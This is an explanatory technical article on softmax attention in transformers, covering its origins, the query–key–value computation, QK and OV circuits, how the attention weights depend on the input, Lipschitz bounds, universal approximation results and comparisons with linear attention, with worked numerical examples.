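# Softmax attention: how its weights depend on the input, and what they explain about a model

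## What does an attention layer compute?

Attention is an operation in neural networks that moves information between positions in a text. It is a central part of the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for building large language models. For each position, an attention layer computes a set of weights over other positions and takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions. The weights depend on the text, so they differ from one sentence to another.

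Each attention weight is a number between zero and one for a pair of positions in the text. The weights are therefore easy to display, for example as a heat map over the words of a sentence, and people often read these displays as a record of what the model relied on. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019. To judge the dispute, readers need to know how a model computes the weights and what it multiplies them by.

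### Origins in machine translation

Attention began as an addition to recurrent neural networks, which process a text one token at a time. These networks keep a hidden state, a vector that they update at each step using the previous state and the new input. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps, which helps it carry information over longer stretches of text.

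Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and another, the decoder, to generate the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed length was a bottleneck, because a long sentence had to fit into the same number of components as a short one. Their system instead kept one vector for every source word. Before each new word of the translation, a small neural network scored every source vector against the decoder's current state. A softmax turned the scores into weights that sum to one, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the source vectors. On English-to-French translation, the version trained on sentences of up to 50 words reached 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference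 translations. The comparable system without attention reached 17.82. Its quality dropped sharply on long sentences, while the new system's quality held up even at 50 words or more.

Recurrent networks still did most of the computation in that design, and they made training slow because a recurrent network cannot compute step 20 before it has finished step 19. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and introduced the transformer, a translation model in which only attention carries information between positions. Any two positions in a layer then connect directly, however far apart they are, and the layer can process all positions of a training text at once. Like its predecessors, the original transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Many modern language models keep only a decoder, which generates text from left to right.

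### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, describes a tokenizer that splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". An embedding matrix assigns each token in the vocabulary a vector. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, this vector has 512 components, and in large models it can have tens of thousands.

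The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at each position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the sum of what earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all layers pass information to later ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the current position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

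Transformers contain two main kinds of layer. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within a position, and attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use a name from three sentences earlier. After the first attention layer, the vector at a position also holds information from other positions, so an attention weight on that position in a later layer is no longer simply a weight on its token.

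### Queries, keys and values

The unit of an attention layer is the head. A head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The three products are the position's query, key and value. The layer compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, and the value is the information that a position contributes to the others. The three matrices stay the same after training, while the queries, keys and values change with the text.

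From these vectors the head computes its output in three steps. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of components in a query or key. The result is the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights, and the head uses the weights to average the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

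Implementations do this for all positions together. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the three steps become the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ is a table of dot products with one row per query and one column per key. The softmax acts on each row separately, so the entries in each row of the resulting table are non-negative and sum to one. This table of weights is the head's attention pattern on that text. Multiplying it by $V$ gives one weighted average of the value vectors per row.

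For example, a single query might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three tokens, each with a two-component value.

| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (4, 3) | (0.360, 0.270) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.427, 0.515) |

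The output for this query is (0.427, 0.515). The first token receives about two thirds of the weight and the third token receives 9 per cent. Even a token with a score of zero receives some weight, because the exponential of any finite score is positive.

A score depends on only one query and one key, and unlike a weight, it can be negative or arbitrarily large. A weight depends on all the scores in its row. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.422, even though the first token's score stays the same. The exponential and the division by the sum make the softmax nonlinear, but the weighted average that follows is linear in the values.

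Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of a query and a key are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $d$. With 64 components, dot products would typically be around 8 in size, and a softmax over numbers that far apart gives nearly all the weight to one position. Its gradients, which the network learns from, are then extremely small. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1. The scores in the example could come from queries and keys with four components and dot products of 4, 2 and 0. Without the scaling, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

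### The causal mask and positional information

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token during training. Decoders therefore apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions receive no weight, and the remaining weights still sum to one. If the query in the example belongs to the third token of a longer text, every later token has weight zero and the three weights in the table do not change. The attention pattern of a decoder head is therefore triangular, and its first row has a single nonzero entry, equal to one. Encoder models such as BERT process a complete text rather than generate one, so they apply no causal mask, and each position can receive information from both sides.

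The formula does not include word order, so the model has to receive positional information in some other way. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector of sines and cosines to each embedding. The rotary method, now common, instead makes the query and key transformations depend on position. Kamath and colleagues note that this influence on the scores is not present in the residual stream.

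### Several heads in one layer

A single set of weights per query is restrictive because it blends everything it collects into one average. A transformer layer therefore runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer. Each head's queries, keys and values have 64 components, so the eight heads together match the 512 components of the residual stream. In their English-to-German translation tests, a single large head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting with the same amount of computation, and 32 very small heads also did slightly worse than eight.

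The usual description of what happens next is that the layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out an equivalent description that is easier to reason about. One can cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and give each head its own output matrix $W_O$. The layer's result is then a plain sum:

$$\text{layer output at } i = \sum_h W_O^h \, o_i^h$$

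In this form, each head works independently of the others in its layer and adds its output to the residual stream. A head can still affect heads in later layers, because they take their input from the stream it has changed.

The original translation model produces 144 attention patterns for a single sentence pair. Each of its six encoder layers applies attention once, and each of its six decoder layers applies it twice, once to the translation so far and once to the source sentence. That makes 18 applications of attention, each with eight heads that produce one pattern apiece. Anyone who cites "the attention weights" of the model has to choose among these patterns or combine them.

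### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

A head has four matrices, but they act only in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas above gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T \, W_Q^T W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{head output at } i = \sum_j a_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the head's QK circuit, and the second, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, its OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it adds to the residual stream once it attends there. On this view, queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. The multiplied-out matrices are far larger than their factors, so running a model with them would be inefficient, but they are convenient for analysis because each describes one complete function of the head.

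In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, we can extend both circuits to the vocabulary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines the extended circuits using the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$ gives the attention score between any two tokens, and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ shows how attending to a token changes the logit of each next token. Both are tables with one row and one column per vocabulary entry, so for the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues used, each has about 2.5 billion entries.

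The largest entries in these tables correspond to recognisable phrases, and some of them show a limitation of the head. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the QK circuit gives a high score to the earlier token "keep". The OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". Its output depends only on "keep", not on the current token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their one-layer models.

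In larger models, the two circuits act on residual stream vectors to which earlier layers have added information, so the match need not be between particular words. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active in rhyming verse. At the word "gleam", this head attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break that followed the same sound earlier. Its OV circuit copies the line break, which makes a line break more likely as the next token. The attention pattern alone shows a link between "gleam" and a line break, but not that the match is based on sound or that the head copies the line break.

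### Why the weights invited interpretation

Researchers interpreted attention weights from the beginning. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source vector in generating the next word, and they plotted the weights as a grid of source words against translated words. In one plot, where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the weights link "zone" to "Area" and then move back one word at a time, as the French order requires. In another, where "the man" becomes "l'homme", the weights link the French article to both English words, which makes sense because the article's form depends on the noun. The evidence was four sample sentences and the judgement that the links agreed with linguistic intuition. This is good evidence that the weights look sensible, but weaker evidence that they account for the translation.

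Vaswani and colleagues similarly suggested that attention in the transformer could have the side benefit of making models more interpretable. Their appendix shows heads that link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and two heads that appear to link the pronoun "its" to what it refers to. Elhage and colleagues trace the study of transformer attention patterns to visualisations by Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still lists "some interpretability" among the method's advantages.

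Several properties of attention weights encourage people to read them as explanations. The model already computes them, so obtaining them takes no extra work. They refer to positions in the text, which a person can read, and they sum to one, so a weight of 0.665 seems to mean that a token was responsible for two thirds of something. The name "attention" probably contributes too, because a person who attends to a word is usually using it.

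The rest of the head is harder to interpret. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention, since a value is a dense vector whose individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person can name. In the worked example, anyone can interpret a weight of 0.090 as a small share, but the value (4, 3) that it multiplies can't be interpreted without knowing what the later layers do with those two numbers. A plot of attention weights omits the values, which is one source of the later doubts about using such plots as explanations.

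## In what sense is attention linear, and where does its nonlinearity come from?

Averaging vectors with fixed weights is linear, but an attention head computes its weights from the same vectors it averages. Many methods for interpreting transformers keep the linear part and ignore how the weights depend on the input, so it matters how much that dependence contributes.

### Averaging with a frozen pattern

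A function $f$ is linear if $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$ and $f(cx) = c f(x)$ for any number $c$. A head meets both conditions if an analyst records its attention pattern on one text and holds the pattern constant while the inputs vary. Researchers call this a frozen pattern. The output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$$

with constant $a_{ij}$, so the formula contains only additions and multiplications by constants. The output matrix $W_O$ is another constant, so what the head adds to the residual stream is also linear in the inputs. In the three-token example above, the output was (0.427, 0.515). If the weights stay frozen and every input vector doubles, every value doubles too, and the output becomes (0.853, 1.030).

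Linearity lets an attention output be split exactly into a sum of terms, one per token. Because the residual stream is also a sum, each term splits further into one piece per earlier component. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns for this purpose in attention-only models. The attribution graphs of the Transformer Circuits Thread, which trace an output back through a model's features, also rely on freezing the patterns.

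### How the pattern depends on the input

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) writes the average as $PX$, where $P$ is the pattern and the rows of $X$ are the input vectors. The map from $X$ to $PX$ is not linear, because $P$ is a nonlinear function of $X$. This dependence on $X$ lets one head pick out different words in different texts, and it arises in two steps.

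The first step is the score, which multiplies two projections of the input, the query and the key. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but an estimate from the gradient gives a drop of 360. The gradient adds the effect through the query, with the key held constant, to the effect through the key, with the query held constant.

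The second step is the softmax, which turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If every input vector in the three-token example doubles, the queries and keys both double, so the scores quadruple from 2, 1 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.982 | (0.2, 0) | (0.196, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.036) |
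| 3 | 0 | 0.0003 | (8, 6) | (0.003, 0.002) |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | (0.199, 0.038) |

Doubling every input shrinks the output to (0.199, 0.038), whereas a linear map would double it to (0.853, 1.030). The third token, whose large value vector supplied most of the original output's first component, now has almost no weight.

Attention would be nonlinear in its inputs even without the softmax. If the head used the raw scores as weights, doubling the inputs would multiply the scores by four and the values by two, so the output would grow eightfold.

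### The two terms of the derivative

The derivative of the output shows how much each route contributes when the input changes slightly. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$do_i = \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\, dv_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j v_j\, da_{ij}}_{\text{weight term}}$$

The value term is the change in the output when the attention pattern is held fixed. The weight term is the change in the output caused by the pattern changing, and computing it requires the derivative of the softmax.

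For one query, write $a_j = e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials. Raising the score $s_k$ increases $Z$, which lowers every weight, and it also increases the numerator of $a_k$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_k} = a_k(1 - a_k), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_j a_k \quad (j \neq k)$$

The table of all these derivatives is the softmax Jacobian, $\text{diag}(a) - aa^T$. Each of its columns sums to zero, because any weight that one token gains must come from the others. Multiplying each change in weight by the corresponding value and adding up gives the effect of one score on the output:

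$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k v_k - a_k \sum_j a_j v_j = a_k (v_k - o)$$

Raising token $k$'s score therefore moves the output towards that token's value, at a rate equal to the token's weight times the distance between the two. In the three-token example, the effects of the three scores are (−0.217, −0.342), (−0.104, 0.119) and (0.322, 0.224). They sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output. The third token has less than a seventh of the first token's weight, but its score has nearly as much influence because its value is far from the output.

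The scores depend on the input through both the query and the key. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give the complete derivative. In the notation used here, if each input vector $x_j$ changes by a small amount $\epsilon_j$, the output changes by

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_V \epsilon_j + \sum_j a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)\,\frac{\epsilon_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, \epsilon_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

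The fraction is the change in the score $s_{ij}$. It has one part from the changed query and one from the changed key.

Suppose the query in the example belongs to the third token and only the first token's vector grows, by 1 per cent. The first token's value and score also grow by 1 per cent, the score from 2 to 2.02. The value term is (0.0007, 0) and the weight term is (−0.0043, −0.0068). The weight term is about twelve times as large, and its first component has the opposite sign.

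### When the weight term vanishes

The expression $a_k(v_k - o)$ is close to zero in three situations:

- **The token has almost no weight.** The factor $a_k$ is then close to zero, and a small rise in the score multiplies a tiny weight by a number only slightly above one.
- **The token has almost all the weight.** The output is then nearly equal to $v_k$, so there is no distance left to go. Every other token has a weight near zero, so the whole weight term vanishes.
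- **The token's value matches the output.** This happens, for example, when all the tokens with substantial weight have similar values.

The doubling example shows the effect of concentration. The table gives the length of the vector $a_k(v_k - o)$ for each token before and after the inputs double.

| Token | Weight before | Effect of score before | Weight after | Effect of score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
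| 1 | 0.665 | 0.406 | 0.982 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.158 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.392 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The first token's score now has about 10 per cent of its earlier effect, and the third token's has less than 1 per cent, even though the value vectors are twice as long.

The same effect slows training, because a network learns from its gradients. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) notes that when one score dominates, the derivatives of the attention weights vanish for all tokens. *Echo* (2026) derives the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query and shows that concentrated attention shrinks it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) finds that evenly spread attention has a similar effect over long sequences, because every weight is small. Its bounds on the gradients of the query and key matrices shrink near both extremes. The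 gradient of the value matrix need not shrink, because it does not pass through the softmax.

Gradients can be a misleading measure of importance when tokens have similar values. Edin and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves its weight to the other one. Removing both changes the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and proved that it makes the gradients of the scores small even when the scores matter jointly. To correct for it, they recompute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights and brings in tokens with different values. Their full method, which also corrects for normalisation and for the double counting described above, outperformed existing gradient-based methods at attributing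 outputs to input tokens. Because it combines three corrections, that result doesn't show how much the softmax correction contributed.

A large change in a score can also have a large effect even when the derivative is small. In the doubled example, the derivative predicts that raising the third token's score from 0 to 8 will move the output by about (0.021, 0.016). Instead, the third token ties with the first at a weight of 0.495 each, and the output moves by (3.864, 2.953), 188 times as far. *AtP* (2024), a study of how to locate the components behind a model's behaviour, reports the same problem with gradient estimates for queries and keys. If only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and a straight line drawn from a flat end misses the rise in the middle. *AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights for each changed query or key and uses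 the gradient only for later steps. For all queries and keys together, this recomputation takes less compute than running the model twice.

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

A frozen-pattern analysis keeps the value term and drops the weight term. If the first token's vector doubles in the original example while the other two stay the same, this analysis predicts an output of (0.493, 0.515). But doubling the vector also raises the first token's score to 4 and its weight to 0.936, so the true output is (0.256, 0.098). The first component falls by 40 per cent, whereas the analysis predicts a small rise.

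The omission sometimes does little harm. In the limit Castin and colleagues studied, where all the input vectors grow longer, each query's weight concentrates on a single token, except in exact ties, and the derivative approaches the value term alone. We can then predict the effect of small changes correctly while holding the attention weights fixed. However, they consider this limit an oversimplified model of real attention, in which a query usually gives noticeable weight to more than one token. Concentrated attention can also switch to another token when the input changes enough, as the jump to a score of 8 showed.

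Freezing the attention pattern also leaves out why the head attends where it does. In the rhyming head described earlier, the match between vowel sounds affects the output only through the scores, which the analysis holds fixed. For this reason, Edin and colleagues object to attribution methods that treat attention weights as constants, saying that such methods discard "potentially crucial information".

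### How sharply the output can react

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ such that a change in the input never moves the output by more than $K$ times the size of the change. For a linear map, $K$ depends only on the matrix. A function like $e^x$ has no such constant, because its slope grows without limit.

The softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved this, where many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1. The main step uses the Jacobian above. In row $k$, the diagonal entry is $a_k(1 - a_k)$, and the other entries have the same total size, so the absolute values sum to $2a_k(1 - a_k)$. This is never more than 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when $a_k$ is one half. An inequality between matrix norms then extends the bound to all the $\ell_p$ norms, which are the standard ways of measuring distance. In tests that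 applied small random perturbations to real attention scores, Nair measured ratios of output change to input change of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, so trained models come close to the limit.

Yudin and colleagues independently obtained the figure of 1/2 for ordinary Euclidean distance, along with a bound that depends on the weights. If $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in a row, the softmax's sensitivity there is at most $a_{(1)}(1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)})$. This bound reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally, which is when small changes in the scores can shift a head's weights most.

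A complete attention head has no such limit. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because its scores and values can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow with one-dimensional inputs. If a token's input is 0, its query and all its scores are 0, so its output is the plain average of all the inputs. A small move away from 0 gives each other token a score proportional to that token's own input. The output's rate of change therefore includes a term proportional to the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit.

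For example, take three tokens with inputs 0, 10 and −10, and set all the head's matrices to 1. The first token's output is 0. If its input changes to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.76, nearly 58 times the change in input. If the other two inputs are 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to almost 100.

Inputs this extreme do not occur freely in a transformer, because normalisation layers keep the vectors within a fixed range. Attention does have a Lipschitz constant on such a range, as Kim and colleagues point out. Castin and colleagues showed that for vectors no longer than $R$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the constant is at most

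$$\sqrt{3}\, \lVert W_V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (4n + 1) + n}$$

where $A$ is the query-key product divided by $\sqrt{d}$ and the double bars measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. For fixed matrices and fixed $R$, this grows with the square root of the text's length. The square root can arise even with a frozen pattern. If all $n$ tokens attend to the same token, a change of one unit in that token's value moves all $n$ outputs by one unit, and the combined distance over the sequence is $\sqrt{n}$.

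The bound describes the worst case. Castin and colleagues also measured the local constant, which is the largest possible rate of change at one particular input, on ordinary text. They used excerpts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. Fourth-root growth from 2 to 100 tokens is a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7.1 for square-root growth. The constant did grow with the square root on inputs they constructed to make the output change sharply.

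In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than the square root. Castin and colleagues traced this to the model's learned position vectors, which make the length of the normalised vectors depend on the length of the text. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$, but it means that the slower growth does not hold for all trained language models. The measurements also stop at 100 tokens, and current models process much longer texts.

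Bounds based only on the sizes of the inputs and matrices don't depend on how a head distributes its weights. Yudin and colleagues accounted for the distribution by bounding the value term and the weight term separately. Their bound can grow faster with sequence length than Castin and colleagues' bound, but it was tighter across the heads of a large vision transformer with 196 positions. Concentrated attention made the weight term small in that model, which is consistent with the formula $a_k(v_k - o)$.

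### The transformer's other nonlinear parts

Attention is one of several sources of nonlinearity in a transformer. A normalisation layer divides each vector by a measure of its size, and most current models apply one before every attention layer. Doubling a residual stream vector therefore does not change what the next head receives, so the doubling example describes a head in isolation. Changes in a vector's direction do reach the head, and the derivative above applies to them.

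Attention is nonlinear in how it combines positions, while the MLP layers are nonlinear within each position. The MLP layers contain activation functions, which are nonlinear and act on each component separately. Qwen 3 uses Swish, which multiplies a number by an S-shaped function of that number. The result is close to the original number if that number is large and positive, and close to zero if it is large and negative.

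In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) studied several open-weight models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given text, such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden froze the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. This left one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

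This precision does not mean that the models are nearly linear, since $x^2$ can be treated the same way. Freezing one of its two factors at $x = 3$ gives $3x$, which equals exactly 9 at that point. But at $x = 4$, $3x$ gives 12 instead of 16, and even at $x = 3$ its slope is 3 instead of 6. Golden's matrices likewise reproduce the output only for the text on which Golden computed them. They fail even for inputs close to that text and have to be recomputed for every new one.

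## How much of what a transformer can do depends on input-dependent mixing?

If each head used the same attention weights for every text, attention would be a fixed linear map between positions, and the MLP and normalisation layers would have to supply all of the model's nonlinearity. Theorists have worked out which functions attention can compute because its weights depend on the input, and experimenters have measured how much worse a model becomes when they replace those weights with fixed ones.

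### Attention without MLP layers

A universal approximation theorem states that a given type of network can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. Earlier theorems of this kind for transformers relied on the MLP layers. Two papers from 2025 prove such theorems using only softmax attention and linear maps. Both cover any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a compact domain, which in practice means that the inputs stay within fixed limits.

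The first proof, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, makes attention imitate a ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Networks of ReLUs are known to be universal approximators, so a good imitation is enough. The version they imitate is clipped: it returns a number $y$ unchanged if $y$ lies between two limits, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. They place evenly spaced points $L_k$ between the limits, give each point its own key, and let the head select the point nearest to $y$. The negative squared distance expands to

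$$-(y - L_k)^2 = 2yL_k - L_k^2 - y^2$$

The term $y^2$ is the same for every point, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are the dot product of a query $(y, 1)$ with a key $(2L_k, -L_k^2)$, so they can serve as an attention score. Multiplying the scores by a large factor gives nearly all the weight to the nearest point, whose value is $L_k$.

For example, suppose the points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the factor is 1,000. An input of 0.6 gives the point 0.5 a weight above 0.9999, so the output is 0.5. An input of 1.7 is nearest to 1, so the output is 1, which matches the clipped function. The error is at most the spacing between points, plus a small amount because the softmax always gives the other points some weight. More points or more heads reduce this error. To approximate a whole function, a first attention layer uses many clipped ReLUs to locate the input within the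 domain, and a second layer selects the function value stored for that location. A plain softmax can replace the second layer.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, need only one layer with one head to approximate a continuous function. They cut the domain into small cubes and use the head as a lookup table, in which each cube has a key based on its centre $v_j$ and a value equal to the target function at that centre. With the whole input sequence written as one long vector $z$, the score for a cube is $v_j \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_j \rVert^2$, which is highest for the nearest centre, for the same reason as above. A sharp softmax selects that cube. Because the target function is continuous, its value at the centre of a small enough cube is close to its value anywhere else in the cube.

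In both constructions, all the nonlinearity comes from how the attention weights depend on the input. If those weights were fixed, the same layers could compute only linear functions plus a constant, no matter how many were stacked.

The theorems set no practical limit on size. For an input of 10 tokens with 10 components each, a grid that divides every component into 10 intervals needs a lookup table with $10^{100}$ cubes. Liu and colleagues show that far fewer regions are enough when the real inputs occupy a small part of the domain. The theorems also use more powerful linear maps than an ordinary transformer, whose query, key and value matrices act on each position separately. In Liu and colleagues' proof, the linear step already combines positions, and in Hu and colleagues' single-head construction, it adds extra positions to hold the points $L_k$.

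Neither theorem shows what trained models do, since both prove only that suitable matrices exist. Liu and colleagues call their proofs "constructive rather than prescriptive" for training. Training may not find these solutions easily, because they need almost all the weight on one key, where the derivatives of the softmax are close to zero.

### Softmax compared with linear attention

Many researchers have tried to replace the softmax with something cheaper. In linear attention, a function $\phi$ transforms each query and key separately, and the weight is the dot product of the results. The sum over positions can then be rearranged:

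$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j = H_i\, \phi(q_i), \qquad H_i = H_{i-1} + v_i\, \phi(k_i)^T$$

Softmax attention compares each query with every earlier key, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead updates one fixed-size matrix $H$ once per token, and is named for the fact that its cost grows linearly with the length of the text. Its mixing still depends on the input, because the queries and keys do. Even if $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, so that the weights are the raw dot products, the output is nonlinear in the inputs, as described earlier. Comparing the two methods therefore shows what the softmax adds, but measuring what input-dependent mixing adds would require a comparison with a fixed average.

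Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, relate the two through the Taylor series of the exponential:

$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Keeping only the $q \cdot k$ term in the Taylor series of softmax's exponential gives linear attention. Every later term also has a running matrix, like the hidden state of a recurrent network, but the matrix for the $n$th power has $d^n$ columns, where $d$ is the number of components in a query. With $d = 64$, that is 64 columns for the first power, 4,096 for the second and 262,144 for the third. The higher powers involve products of several components, which linear attention can't represent in its single small matrix.

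They then trained language models with the Llama 2 architecture and about 300 million parameters. Softmax attention reached a clearly lower loss than every version of linear attention they tested. As they added powers of $q \cdot k$ one by one, the loss moved smoothly towards that of softmax, and with powers up to the tenth the difference was negligible. Dividing the weighted sum by its own norm, instead of by the sum of the exponentials (the softmax denominator), gave the same loss curve, including in models of about 2 billion parameters. In these experiments, the exponential of the dot product mattered more than having weights that sum to one.

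A lower loss doesn't show which tasks benefit. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies single-location regression, a task that isolates retrieval. Each input is a sequence of $L$ random vectors, and the label depends on only one of them, through its projection onto a hidden direction $v^*$. A second hidden direction $k^*$ indicates which vector is relevant. In one version of the task, the relevant vector is shifted along $k^*$. In the other, vectors with a larger projection onto $k^*$ are more likely to be relevant, and in the limit of a strong signal the relevant vector is always the one with the largest projection. The model is a single attention layer with no separate queries, which learns one direction for scoring the vectors and one for reading out their values.

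With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk in both versions. This is the lowest error that any method can achieve, even one that knows both hidden directions. Linear attention, with weights of one plus the score, does not. For the largest-projection task with fixed $L$, softmax makes no error at all, while the best linear error is

$$1 - \frac{1 + f(L)^2}{L}$$

where $f(L)$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal numbers. This comes to about 0.66 for 10 vectors, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000, and always answering zero gives an error of 1. The formula assumes that the two learned directions do not mix, which the authors supported with numerical checks of training but did not prove in general.

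Normalisation mattered more in the settings that Duranthon and colleagues tested than in Mongaras and Larson's language models. Linear attention did worse when the sequence length varied, because its weights aren't rescaled to suit the length. A normalised alternative that replaced the exponential with a slower-growing function avoided that problem but still did worse than softmax. With limited training data, softmax no longer reached the best possible error, but it beat linear attention in every setting.

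They also reproduce Shen and colleagues' 2024 measurements of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Softmax models and alternatives that need less computation performed similarly on tests of general language ability, but the softmax models were consistently better at finding a fact hidden in a long text. Real softmax models therefore show an advantage similar to the one in the simplified task.

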